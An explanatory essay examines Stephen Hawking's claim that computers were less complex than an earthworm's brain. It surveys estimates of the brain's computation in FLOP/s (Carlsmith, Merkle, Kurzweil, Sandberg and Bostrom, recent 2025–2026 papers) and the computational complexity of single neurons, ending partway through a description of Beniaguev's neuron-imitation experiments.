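# Comparing the Computing Power of Machines and Brains

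## Hawking's earthworm remark and the terms needed to test it

Comparisons of the computing power of machines and brains usually count the basic operations each can carry out per second. A computer's figure comes from the maker's specification or a timed test, but a brain's has to be estimated, and published estimates differ by many factors of ten. People care about the comparison mostly because of the idea that a machine will be about as intelligent as an animal once it has about as much computing power. Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) have relied on that idea for decades. The Cambridge theoretical physicist Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) stated it briefly in a remark about an earthworm.

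Hawking made the remark at the White House on 6 March 1998, in a lecture on the next thousand years of science. Physics World reported it the following day in *Stephen Hawking goes to Washington* (1998). He was arguing against the future shown in *Star Trek*, in which people centuries from now have better machines but the same minds. In *Science in the Next Millennium*, the text of the lecture, he expected both people and machines to grow more complex. For DNA, he defined complexity as the number of bits of information in the molecule, which is roughly the number of its chemical letters. He estimated that evolution had recently been adding about one bit a year. He thought genetic engineering could go much faster, and that humans needed to become more complex "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones".

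Hawking said that computers had the advantage of speed but "show no sign of intelligence". He did not find this surprising, because the computers of the day were "less complex than the brain of an earthworm". But computers followed Moore's Law, the rule of thumb from Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, which Hawking gave as a doubling of speed and complexity every 18 months. He granted that such growth could not last forever but thought it would probably continue until computers were about as complex as the human brain. He argued that if very complicated molecules can make humans intelligent, then equally complicated circuits can make computers act intelligently, and that intelligent computers could presumably design better ones. He thought "not much of this" would happen in the next hundred years.

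### The argument in steps

Set out in order, with the question that each step raises, the argument runs like this:

1. Computers are fast. What can a faster machine do that a slower one, running the same program for longer, cannot?
2. Computers show no sign of intelligence. That was a fair description in 1998 and is not one now, so how closely have the abilities of AI systems followed their computing power?
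3. The reason is that computers are less complex than an earthworm's brain. Were they? To answer, someone has to put a number on the worm and a number on a computer of 1998.
4. Complexity will keep doubling until computers match the human brain. How much computing does a human brain do, and when does a machine get there?
5. Intelligence will follow. If so, why has nobody reproduced the behaviour of a worm on hardware that looks more than sufficient for it?

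To explain why the computers of 1998 were not intelligent, Hawking only needs complexity to be necessary for intelligence, so that a machine less complex than a worm could not be intelligent. To predict intelligent machines, he needs complexity to be sufficient, or nearly so. Complexity could be necessary without being sufficient, and the lecture's only support for moving from the first claim to the second is its comparison between molecules and circuits. That comparison supports the possibility of an intelligent machine but does not explain how anyone would build one.

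Software usually fills that gap. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives the basic objection to forecasts from hardware alone, which is that a machine also needs the right program, and creating that program might be very hard. Hawking does not mention programs in the passage. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about thinking machines, made a similar point when he answered Hawking's later warnings about computers. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that machine intelligence was accelerating much as Hawking said, but attributed this to progress in working out how the brain does what it does as well as to growth in computation.

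The meaning of "complexity" is also unclear. Hawking treats it as different from speed, since he says computers have plenty of speed but too little complexity, yet he has Moore's law drive both. This is consistent, because different quantities can grow at the same rate. But he gives a way to measure the complexity of DNA and none for a computer or a brain. New Humanist's *Why you might not want the most powerful computer imaginable* describes Moore's own observation as a doubling, every 18 to 24 months, of the number of transistors (the tiny switches in a circuit) on a chip. It would be natural to read Hawking's "complexity" as a count of parts too, but transistors and neurons are so different that equal counts would mean little.

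Three years later, Hawking (2001) repeated the passage almost word for word in *The Universe in a Nutshell* and added that there is a trade-off between complexity and speed. The brain's chemical messengers are slow, so a bigger and more complex brain would think more slowly: "We can be quick-witted or very intelligent, but not both." Electronic circuits face the same trade-off, though their signals are much faster. Making circuits smaller eases it for a while. Imitating the brain also helps, because the brain has millions of processors working at once, while an ordinary computer of that time had one executing commands in sequence.

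A caption in the same book makes a different claim, that the worm's brain is ahead of computers "in computational power", and doesn't mention complexity. Computing power usually means the number of working parts multiplied by the rate at which each one works, so a few very fast parts can equal a great many slow ones. Speed therefore counts towards computing power, whereas the lecture treated it as something computers had instead of complexity. Of the two claims, only the caption's can be settled with numbers.

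Hawking's dates are also odd. Doubling every 18 months multiplies a quantity by about a thousand every 15 years, and by about 10^20 in a century. Suppose, unrealistically, that a computer in 1998 was only as complex as one brain cell, and that a human brain is 100 billion times as complex, since it has around 100 billion cells. Closing that gap would take 37 doublings, or about 55 years. By Hawking's own law, computers should therefore match the brain's complexity well within the century in which he expected little to happen. He does not explain this, but perhaps he had mainly the genetic changes in mind, or thought that the doublings would slow down.

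### The later version: no difference in kind

In May 2015 Hawking used the earthworm again, to make another point. Speaking at Google's Zeitgeist conference near London, he said that he saw "no qualitative difference between the brain of an earthworm and a computer", according to an unofficial transcript, *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021). He added that evolution implies there can be no qualitative difference between an earthworm's brain and a human's either, so computers can, in principle, emulate human intelligence or better it. A Tech Monitor news report has the second premise and the conclusion in nearly the same words. A video of the talk, Hawking's *Theoretical Physicist* (2015), went up on 12 May, and Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015), dated 15 May, places the speech earlier that week. This seems to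 be the first time he made the argument in these words.

Hawking kept changing the wording of his remark. When he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge in October 2016, he left out the worm and spoke of "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve (Hawking, 2016, *LCFI Launch*). In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of his posthumous book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), he mentions the worm again and claims that its brain works in a way not significantly different from how a computer computes. The 2018 claim is stronger, because a computer could achieve everything a brain achieves while working quite differently, as an aeroplane flies without flapping.

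Hawking's 1998 remark is a claim about quantity that a measurement could refute, but no measurement of hardware bears on his 2015 remark, which is about what is possible in principle. If a desktop computer of 1998 in fact out-computed the worm, his explanation of why the machines showed no intelligence would be wrong, but his belief that a computer could in principle be intelligent would not be affected. That belief would be wrong if brains do something no computer can do, regardless of how the worm and the desktop compared.

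Hawking's 2015 argument has its own weak point, the word "qualitative". He gives no reason for the first premise, that a worm's brain and a computer are the same kind of thing, and anyone who denies it for humans can deny it for worms too. His appeal to evolution presumably means that brains changed in small steps, none large enough to produce a new kind of thing. That is plausible, but someone could reply that enough small steps can add up to a difference in kind.

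In 1998 Hawking thought a hundred years was too short for much to happen. In 2015 he argued from Moore's Law, which he gave as a doubling of speed and memory capacity every two years, that computers were likely to overtake humans at some point in the next hundred years. This argument used measurable quantities in place of complexity. He was less definite that October in his answers to questions on Reddit, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He said that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would come, and that readers should not trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would or would not come in their lifetime. The threshold he named there was the point at which an AI is better than humans at designing AI, and he did not say how much hardware that would take.

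### Two opposite conclusions from the same machines

If the 1998 passage is quoted only as far as the earthworm, it reads like a sceptic dismissing artificial intelligence because computers are fast but stupid. Many people reasoned that way in the 1990s. In May 1997, ten months before the lecture, IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Plotnitsky (1997) wrote in *Penrose's Triangles* that some people, including Kasparov, took the defeat as a humiliation because "crude number-crunching" had beaten a great chess mind. He added that everyone acknowledged that Deep Blue could not think.

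The best-known sceptic was the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose, who had worked with Hawking on black holes and the origin of the universe. Plotnitsky relates that one of his illustrations was a pair of chess problems that mediocre players solve easily but that Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, could not. Alone, these are weak evidence, since one program's failure does little to show that every program must fail. Penrose's main argument was that human understanding does something no computation can do. He based this on his reading of Gödel's theorem, which says, roughly, that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. To explain how the brain does this, he looked to physics that nobody has yet worked out. Hollis Johnson's review of *The Large, the Small, and the Human Mind*, the book in which Penrose summed up his argument,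 quotes him as holding that the brain's physical action "cannot even be simulated computationally". If that is right, computers could not match the brain just by becoming faster or having more parts. Plotnitsky notes that Penrose called the proposal speculative.

The opposite conclusion is that the machines were merely too small. A review of Penrose's first book on the subject in the New York Review of Books described the view he was attacking, that computers as complex as the human brain will be conscious and will think as we do. According to Discover's 1994 article *Quantum Consciousness*, most AI researchers said that the programs of the day were still far too simple, whereas Hawking's remark was about computers. Penrose replied that most brain cells do unconscious work, such as processing images and controlling muscles, and only a small part of the brain seems to serve conscious thought,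 so it is hard to see consciousness as a product of complexity alone.

Hawking held the second view, but claimed only that circuits could make computers "act in an intelligent way". Because this is a claim about behaviour, Penrose's objections have less force against it. Hawking dismissed "true intelligence" with the words "whatever that may be", and was one of three critics who replied to Penrose in the 1997 book. Humphrys (2000), in *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science*, complained that discussion of AI swung between the claim that it was impossible, which he attributed to Penrose, and the claim that it was easy and would happen soon. He thought both were mistaken.

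### Neurons, operations and training

Putting numbers on "complexity" requires some terms from neuroscience and computing. In the standard picture, as Carlsmith describes it, a human brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that send and receive signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the cell fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which runs down a long fibre whose branches meet other cells at synapses. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The average size of this effect is the synapse's strength, or "weight", which changes with the history of activity in both cells. Most estimates of the brain's computation begin by counting the arrivals of spikes at synapses, each of which Carlsmith calls a "spike through synapse". This picture leaves out a good deal, including chemicals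 that spread through the surrounding tissue and direct electrical links between cells, and experts disagree about how much of this a model of the brain can ignore.

A computer's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores in a form of scientific notation. In 2020 Carlsmith put the V100, a processor that sold for roughly $10,000, at about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4×10^17. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Fugaku is between three and four orders of magnitude faster than the V100. Older comparisons use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is any single command to the processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A hundred million MIPS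 is 10^14 instructions per second. Because an instruction is not the same as a FLOP, figures in the two units can be compared only roughly.

A FLOP/s figure for a brain estimates how much arithmetic per second would be enough for a computer, with the right program, to perform the brain's tasks. It does not imply that the brain itself does arithmetic. The figure also leaves out memory and the speed at which data move around the machine, and Carlsmith warns that these often limit a system's performance in practice.

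The remaining terms come from AI. An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, multiplying them by adjustable numbers called parameters. People often compare a parameter to a synapse, because each sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Programmers set the parameters by training the network rather than by hand. The network works through a very large number of examples, and after each batch a procedure shifts the parameters slightly towards better answers. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained by playing about five million games against itself. Running a model means using it once training has fixed the parameters, and it takes far less computation than training. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion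 times as much.

A machine with as many FLOP/s as a brain might be able to run a program as capable as the brain, if somebody had one, but still be far too slow to produce that program by training. The gap between running and training ResNet-152 is modest in everyday terms. At full speed, a V100 could classify ten thousand pictures in a second and would need a little over a day to train the network.

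## Estimating the brain's computation from neurons, synapses and spikes

The usual way to put a FLOP/s figure on a brain is to count its spikes through synapses and guess how much arithmetic a computer would need to stand in for each one. The formula is a single multiplication:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per neuron per second × operations per spike through synapse

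Carlsmith calls this kind of estimate the "mechanistic method" because it starts from the brain's working parts. He justifies counting signals by arguing that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. If so, a program that reproduced the signals of every relevant cell would perform as the brain does, even if it left out most of what happens inside the cells.

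The formula covers only what happens at synapses. To get a total, Carlsmith adds the computation needed for working out when each neuron fires, for learning, and for any other signals that matter.

### A worked example

The number of neurons is the best-established input. A 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues found about 86 billion in the adult male brain, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^11. Synapses are harder to count because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain.

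People disagree more about the firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates use about that rate as the average. Recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these may be too high, since recording methods tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Lennie (2003) used the cortex's energy supply to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 with assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to use 1 to 10, but he gives most weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1.

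The last input is the number of operations per event. In the simplest model, each arriving spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes a computer one addition, or one FLOP. Artificial networks also multiply each input by its weight, but a spike either arrives or does not, so no multiplication is needed. The addition does not need to be very precise. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith cites studies in which a synapse's strength holds roughly five bits of information or fewer, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

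The simple model treats the effect of a spike as instantaneous, although in a real neuron it rises and fades. Sarpeshkar (2010) budgets 40 FLOP for following that rise and fall over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith takes 100 FLOP as his high figure, to cover this and leave some margin for things he has missed. The two ends of the range are then:

- Low: 10^11 neurons × 1,000 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
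- High: 10^11 neurons × 10,000 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

The low and high estimates differ by four orders of magnitude. One comes from the synapse count, one from the firing rate, and two from the number of operations assumed per synaptic event. An exact synapse count would still leave a thousandfold range. The neuron count hardly matters, since using 86 billion instead of 100 billion lowers the estimate by 14%.

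The estimate rises in proportion to the firing rate, so the top of the range becomes 10^18 FLOP per second at 10 spikes per second and 10^19 at 100. Counting only spike arrivals also means treating synapses as needing no computation between spikes, but many brain simulations update every synapse at fixed steps, such as every millisecond. That makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, before counting the FLOP each update needs. At one spike per second, 999 of every 1,000 updates would involve no new spike. Carlsmith regards this waste as an engineering problem and leaves it out of his estimate. A 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues had already avoided it by updating neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

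### Firing and learning

Working out whether neurons fire may take about as much computation as processing spikes at synapses, even though the brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons. A program may have to update each neuron's voltage at every time step, which is a thousand times a second if steps last one millisecond, while a synapse needs processing only when a spike arrives, on average once a second or less.

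The estimate again depends on how the neuron is modeled. With 10^11 neurons, a very simple rule that uses one operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds needs 10^13 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's simplified model needs 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of the currents that produce a spike, need about 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a short summary of his study, expects many computational neuroscientists to think the Hodgkin–Huxley level of detail unnecessary. He uses it as his high figure, so the range is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, although some neuron models need far more computation and would imply about 10^21.

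The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, and Carlsmith counts it among the largest uncertainties in the method. Experience changes the strength of synapses and the electrical properties of neurons, and it adds and removes connections, but neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns. Some of these changes are too rare to require much computation. Adults seem to grow at most hundreds of new neurons a day, and in adult mice only 3% to 5% of the small spines where synapses form appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

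The strength of a synapse can change much more often, so for this Carlsmith borrows costs from learning rules that researchers have already written down:

- A Hebbian rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.
- Gradient descent, the method behind most AI training, roughly doubles the cost of running a network, because it adds one pass backwards through it.
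- In a more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi (2016), each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith very tentatively puts its cost at 2 to 30 times that of a model with one number per synapse.

From these he budgets 1 to 100 FLOP for learning each time a spike crosses a synapse, the same as for the signal itself. Three budgets that each reach 10^17 add up to 3×10^17, which is still 10^17 to the nearest order of magnitude.

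Some experts thought that learning could require much more computation. Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let current through a neuron's membrane, which considerably outnumber synapses. Carlsmith accepts that nobody can rule this out, but argues that not knowing how the brain learns is not in itself a reason to make a large figure the best guess.

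### Signals outside the count

The count leaves out some signals, including neuropeptides, which are larger molecules than the usual transmitters, and gases such as nitric oxide. These can change how whole groups of neurons respond, and they plainly matter to behaviour. But Carlsmith thinks modelling them would add little to a budget that already covers spikes and learning, because such signals are mostly slow, imprecise and infrequent. Leng and Ludwig (2008), whom he cites, describe peptides as "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another, and put the release of oxytocin at one packet per cell every few seconds. In that time, a neuron that fired once a second through 1,000 synapses would cause several thousand spike arrivals. A computer could therefore use thousands of operations on each packet before it doubled even the smallest synaptic budget.

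This reply depends on slow signals also being simple. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that slow processes might still add up if there were enough of them. Eve Marder, who studies small nerve circuits in crustaceans, said that the sharp division between slow and fast processes is partly due to the limits of experiments, and that the two interact. Carlsmith agrees that slow processes are likely, but not guaranteed, to require little computation.

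Glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, raise a similar doubt. Neuroscientists long regarded them mainly as support for neurons, but there is now fairly strong evidence that they do some of the processing. Mu and colleagues (2019) reported that in zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions are not working, then trigger a change in behaviour. Carlsmith replies mainly that there are too few glia to change the estimate much. People used to believe that the brain had ten glial cells for every neuron, but the best counts now give about one. If each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would at most double, while the range of estimates spans a factor of 10,000. Glia also use far less energy than neurons, about 3% as much per cell by one estimate. Comparing them cell by cell may understate their role, though, because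 a single human astrocyte may influence around two million synapses.

Electrical synapses pass current directly from one cell to the next and are fast. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because they seem to be much rarer than chemical synapses and easy to model. One expert suggested treating them as synapses that update at every time step, which could offset their small number. If one synapse in a thousand were electrical and a program updated each of them a thousand times a second, they would need about as many updates as all the chemical synapses would if each received one spike per second.

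Noise could raise or lower the estimate. When a spike arrives, the chance that a synapse releases any transmitter can be below 10% or above 90%, depending on the synapse. A faithful model might have to reproduce that randomness, but Carlsmith expects this to take little computation, since a program can draw random numbers from a simple distribution, and most neural network models leave the randomness out. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it was an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complicated ways.

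Noise can also justify a lower estimate. Izhikevich and Edelman (2007) disturbed a single spike among millions in a simulated network, and within half a second the whole network was firing differently. Real brains keep working through such disturbances, so they probably do not depend on the exact timing of every spike, and a model may not need to reproduce that timing.

Redundancy may also reduce the computation needed. If many neurons do nearly the same thing, a program might only have to describe the group, and Carlsmith lists this among the reasons why even 10^13 FLOP/s could be too high. He mentions it only briefly, but one of his examples helps to show why it is plausible. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit from the crustacean stomach and found that very different settings of the cells and synapses produced much the same rhythm.

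Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than the reasons for going above it. Experts disagree partly because some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the biology and ask for evidence that a simplification keeps everything that matters. Current neuroscience cannot provide either kind of evidence. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor, the 6502. The methods failed to give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information, even though the researchers could observe and alter every part of it.

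### "Enough" is neither "required" nor "equivalent"

After weighing this method against three others, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s could match the human brain at its tasks if it ran the right program. He put the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Both probabilities are his subjective estimates. He consulted more than 30 experts, but his training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

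He explains what "enough" means with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge over a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you know of is an old brick one, and you count 100,000 bricks in it. You now know that 100,000 bricks are enough for such a bridge, but not how many are required, since a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, the brain is only one example of a system that can do what brains do, and we can't tell from counting its parts how much arithmetic the most efficient program would use.

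The method could produce a large overestimate. If you applied it to a computer chip and counted one operation each time a transistor switched, you would get many more FLOP/s than the chip delivers, because a single FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps. Carlsmith mentions overestimates of this kind as a reason to consider figures below 10^13 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, the brain is a better guide to the minimum computation needed than the bridge analogy suggests, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

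The second half of the verdict, that more than 10^21 is probably not required, also means that 10^21 is very probably enough. Neither half gives a figure below which a machine must fail.

"Equivalent" raises a different problem. Suppose that the old bridge is steel. People can certainly build bridges from brick, but the question of how many bricks are equivalent to this one has no answer until somebody says what the bricks are supposed to match. For brains, Carlsmith finds four things that people might mean:

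- the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method at all;
- the FLOP/s needed to do them in a way that resembles the brain's;
- the FLOP/s needed by a program that engineers could actually find, through training or design;
- some other analogy with computers that people have built.

Counting neurons and synapses does not identify the smallest program that could do the brain's tasks. If the program must also resemble the brain, the estimate depends on how close the resemblance has to be, and if it must be one that engineers could find, the estimate depends on their skill. Carlsmith avoids choosing among these requirements by asking only how much computation would be enough.

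### Earlier counts and why they differ

The counting method is much older than his study, and his literature review covers the main examples. The mathematician John von Neumann (1958) assumed that the nervous system has 10^10 nerve cells, each with about 14 impressions per second. He treated these as 14 bits, which gives a total of roughly 10^11 bits per second. Von Neumann's estimate is low mainly because he counted cells and not the connections between them.

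Later writers who counted synapses include Ralph Merkle, Robert Freitas, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and Kurzweil, who made two estimates. The table compares their inputs with Sarpeshkar's and Carlsmith's. The results are only roughly comparable because the units differ, with some writers counting bits, "calculations" or "operations".

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations or bits per event | Result per second |
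|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Freitas (1996) | 10^13 | 10 | 1 | 10^14 bits, or about 10^12 FLOP |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 | 10^17 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2×10^16 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 10^19 |
| Sarpeshkar (2010) | 2.4×10^14 | 5 | 50 | 6×10^16 |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith (2020) | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 |

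Freitas's estimate is the lowest because he assumed only 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, then divided his bits by 64 to convert them into the 64-bit numbers that supercomputers use. Kurzweil's estimates depend heavily on his assumed firing rate of 200 spikes per second. That rate corresponds to a reset time of five milliseconds, so it is closer to a neuron's maximum firing rate than to its average. With 0.1 to 1 spike per second, his 1999 estimate would fall to between 10^13 and 10^14. By 2005 he was allowing 1,000 calculations for each event, to cover how signals interact in the dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives them). That change explains almost all of the rise to 10^19, his upper bound for simulating a person's brain closely enough to capture the personality.

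That several estimates fall around 10^16 is weak evidence that 10^16 is right. Carlsmith points out that simple estimates of this kind differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use, and that if the approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) instead estimated the computation needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. They put a model of whole populations of neurons at 10^15 FLOP/s, a network of individual spiking neurons at 10^18, a model of the cells' metabolism at 10^25 and the random behaviour of single molecules at 10^43. The estimates differ mainly in what counts as a part and how often a program must update it. Their method for spiking networks updates every part a thousand times a second, whereas counting only the spikes that arrive would give about one event per second. Carlsmith notes that their 10^18 does not quite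 fit this method, since 10^15 parts at 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second make 10^19.

Participants in an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation generally agreed that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking networks and metabolism, a span of seven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith thinks the people who chose to attend were probably not typical of the field.

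### Figures in papers from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still depend on these counts. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems with stable goals, personalities and similar traits might exist by 2050. One of his methods divides the world's future computing power by the amount that one mind uses. For a human-sized mind, he uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, which he describes as the amount "needed to replicate brain-like competence in a brain-like way". Carlsmith's main conclusion is that 10^15 is probably enough. Shiller's wording most closely matches a separate Carlsmith figure, a median of about 10^15 for running one particular type of brain model.

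If 10^15 is enough but less might do, dividing by it gives the minimum number of minds the hardware could support. Shiller partly allows for this by suggesting that 10^13 or 10^14 might be closer. He notes that the cerebellum contains a large share of the brain's neurons but has little to do with having a mind, and that people born with only one hemisphere can function normally. His hardware figures also show how much chips have improved since 2020, when reaching 10^15 took about ten V100s. One Nvidia H100, which he lists among the chips of 2024 and 2025, has a peak of 2×10^15 in 16-bit arithmetic.

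Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, asks how much machine cognition a civilisation's energy supply could support, using the brain as the unit. He puts the brain at 10^16 FLOP/s and reports that estimates in the literature run from 10^15 to 10^17. He attributes this spread to differences in which events people count. Counting spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, and adding the processing in dendrites, then the slower signals from chemicals and glia, raises the estimate by orders of magnitude.

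Sharma's explanation is only partly convincing. Carlsmith also counts spikes crossing synapses, at one FLOP each, and gets 10^13 to 10^15, so Sharma's lowest estimate is Carlsmith's highest. Much of the variation between published counts comes from firing rates and synapse numbers, which Sharma leaves out. Sharma says chemical and glial signals raise the estimate, but Carlsmith expects them to add little.

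Sharma says his brain counts are accurate to within a factor of ten, which is too confident given Carlsmith's range. He estimates that the world's data centres could do between 1.8×10^21 and 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s of AI-type work in 2024. That equals about 200,000 to a million brains if each brain does 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 200 million to a billion if each does 10^13.

The highest of these recent figures comes from Ma and Guo (2025), whose *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* models the brain as a collection of small spheres of connected neurons. They estimate its computing power by two methods. One is the counting formula with different numbers. They assume that 86 billion neurons each fire 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second, and they count 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike because a neuron adds up the inputs from that many synapses to produce one. The result is 8.6×10^16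 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s. But their firing rate is the theoretical maximum, set by the brief pause a neuron needs after each spike. With an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same calculation gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's count at one FLOP per arrival.

Ma and Guo's other method starts from memory. They estimate that the brain can store 7.48×10^18 bytes, assume that it can process all of this every 50 milliseconds, and convert the result into 64-bit operations to get 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. They call this storage figure "aggressive" because it assumes that the spheres nest inside one another in four layers. Their conservative figure, without the nesting, is 8.24×10^15 bytes, which converts to about 7×10^15 FLOP/s. Both figures also depend on the assumption that a neuron can register time differences as small as the Planck time, about 5×10^-44 seconds, which the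 paper treats as the physical limit. Ma and Guo acknowledge that the real limit for neurons is unknown and suggest that it may lie between attoseconds and picoseconds (10^-18 to 10^-12 seconds).

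## How much a single neuron computes

Estimates based on counting spikes at synapses assume that the receiving neuron only adds up its inputs and fires if the total is large enough. If real neurons compute much more than this from the same input, the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is too low. One well-known set of computer experiments seems to imply that the top of the range is too low by a factor of 10,000.

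### The weighted sum and what dendrites add

The simplest neuron model goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943, and the units of today's artificial networks descend from a version that Frank Rosenblatt called the perceptron in 1958. Each input x is 1 if a spike arrives and 0 if not, and each has a weight w. The neuron fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

where θ is its threshold. Such a unit has definite limits. Suppose it has two inputs and should fire when exactly one of them is active, a function that logicians call exclusive-or (XOR). It must stay silent when nothing arrives, so θ has to be above zero. Either input alone must make it fire, so each weight has to be at least θ. But then the two inputs together add up to at least 2θ, and the unit fires when it should not. No choice of weights avoids this, although two layers of such units can compute XOR easily.

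The slightly richer integrate-and-fire model adds time. Each arriving spike moves the neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, and the effect fades over tens of milliseconds. In his doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), Beniaguev writes that most neuroscientists still think of a neuron as a sum followed by a threshold, which he considers a shaky foundation for studying circuits.

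His objection is about the dendrites. A pyramidal cell, the main kind of excitatory neuron in the cortex, receives thousands of inputs spread over a branching tree. A spike arriving near the cell body causes a brief change in voltage there, whereas one arriving far out on a branch causes a slower and broader change. One neuron often connects to another at several places on its tree, so a single incoming spike can produce a mixture of brief and slow effects. Beniaguev found that adding these two features to the integrate-and-fire model tripled the number of precisely timed output spikes it could learn to produce.

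The branches also respond non-linearly, so the effect of two inputs together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Much of this is due to the NMDA receptor, a protein in the receiving cell's membrane that passes most current when the transmitter has bound to it and the voltage around it is already raised. Suppose ten synapses are active within a few milliseconds. If they are scattered over the tree, each raises the voltage slightly and the effects roughly add up. If they are close together on one branch, each raises the voltage for its neighbours, which lets in more current and raises the voltage further, and the branch may produce a local spike. NMDA currents last tens of milliseconds, so the inputs need not arrive at exactly the same moment.

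The cell body therefore adds up signals that the branches have already processed. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* notes that three neuroscientists described a pyramidal cell as a two-layer artificial network in 2003. In 2010, Branco, Clark and Häusser activated nine synapses along one branch, 5 milliseconds apart, and found that the voltage reaching the cell body depended on the order of activation.

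### Copying a simulated neuron

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the first chapter of the thesis, Beniaguev and his supervisors, Idan Segev and Michael London, tried to measure this complexity by asking how large an artificial network has to be to predict a neuron's output from its input. Nobody can record every input to a living cell along with its output, so they had the network imitate an existing, very detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. The simulation included the cell's full dendritic tree, with 12 types of ion channel in each piece of dendrite.

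They sent random spikes to synapses all over the tree, at a rate equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses receiving one spike per second each and 2,000 inhibitory ones receiving four. The cell fired about once a second. They recorded more than 200 hours of simulated activity, divided it into one-millisecond steps, and trained networks to predict from the recent input the cell's voltage at each step and whether it would fire.

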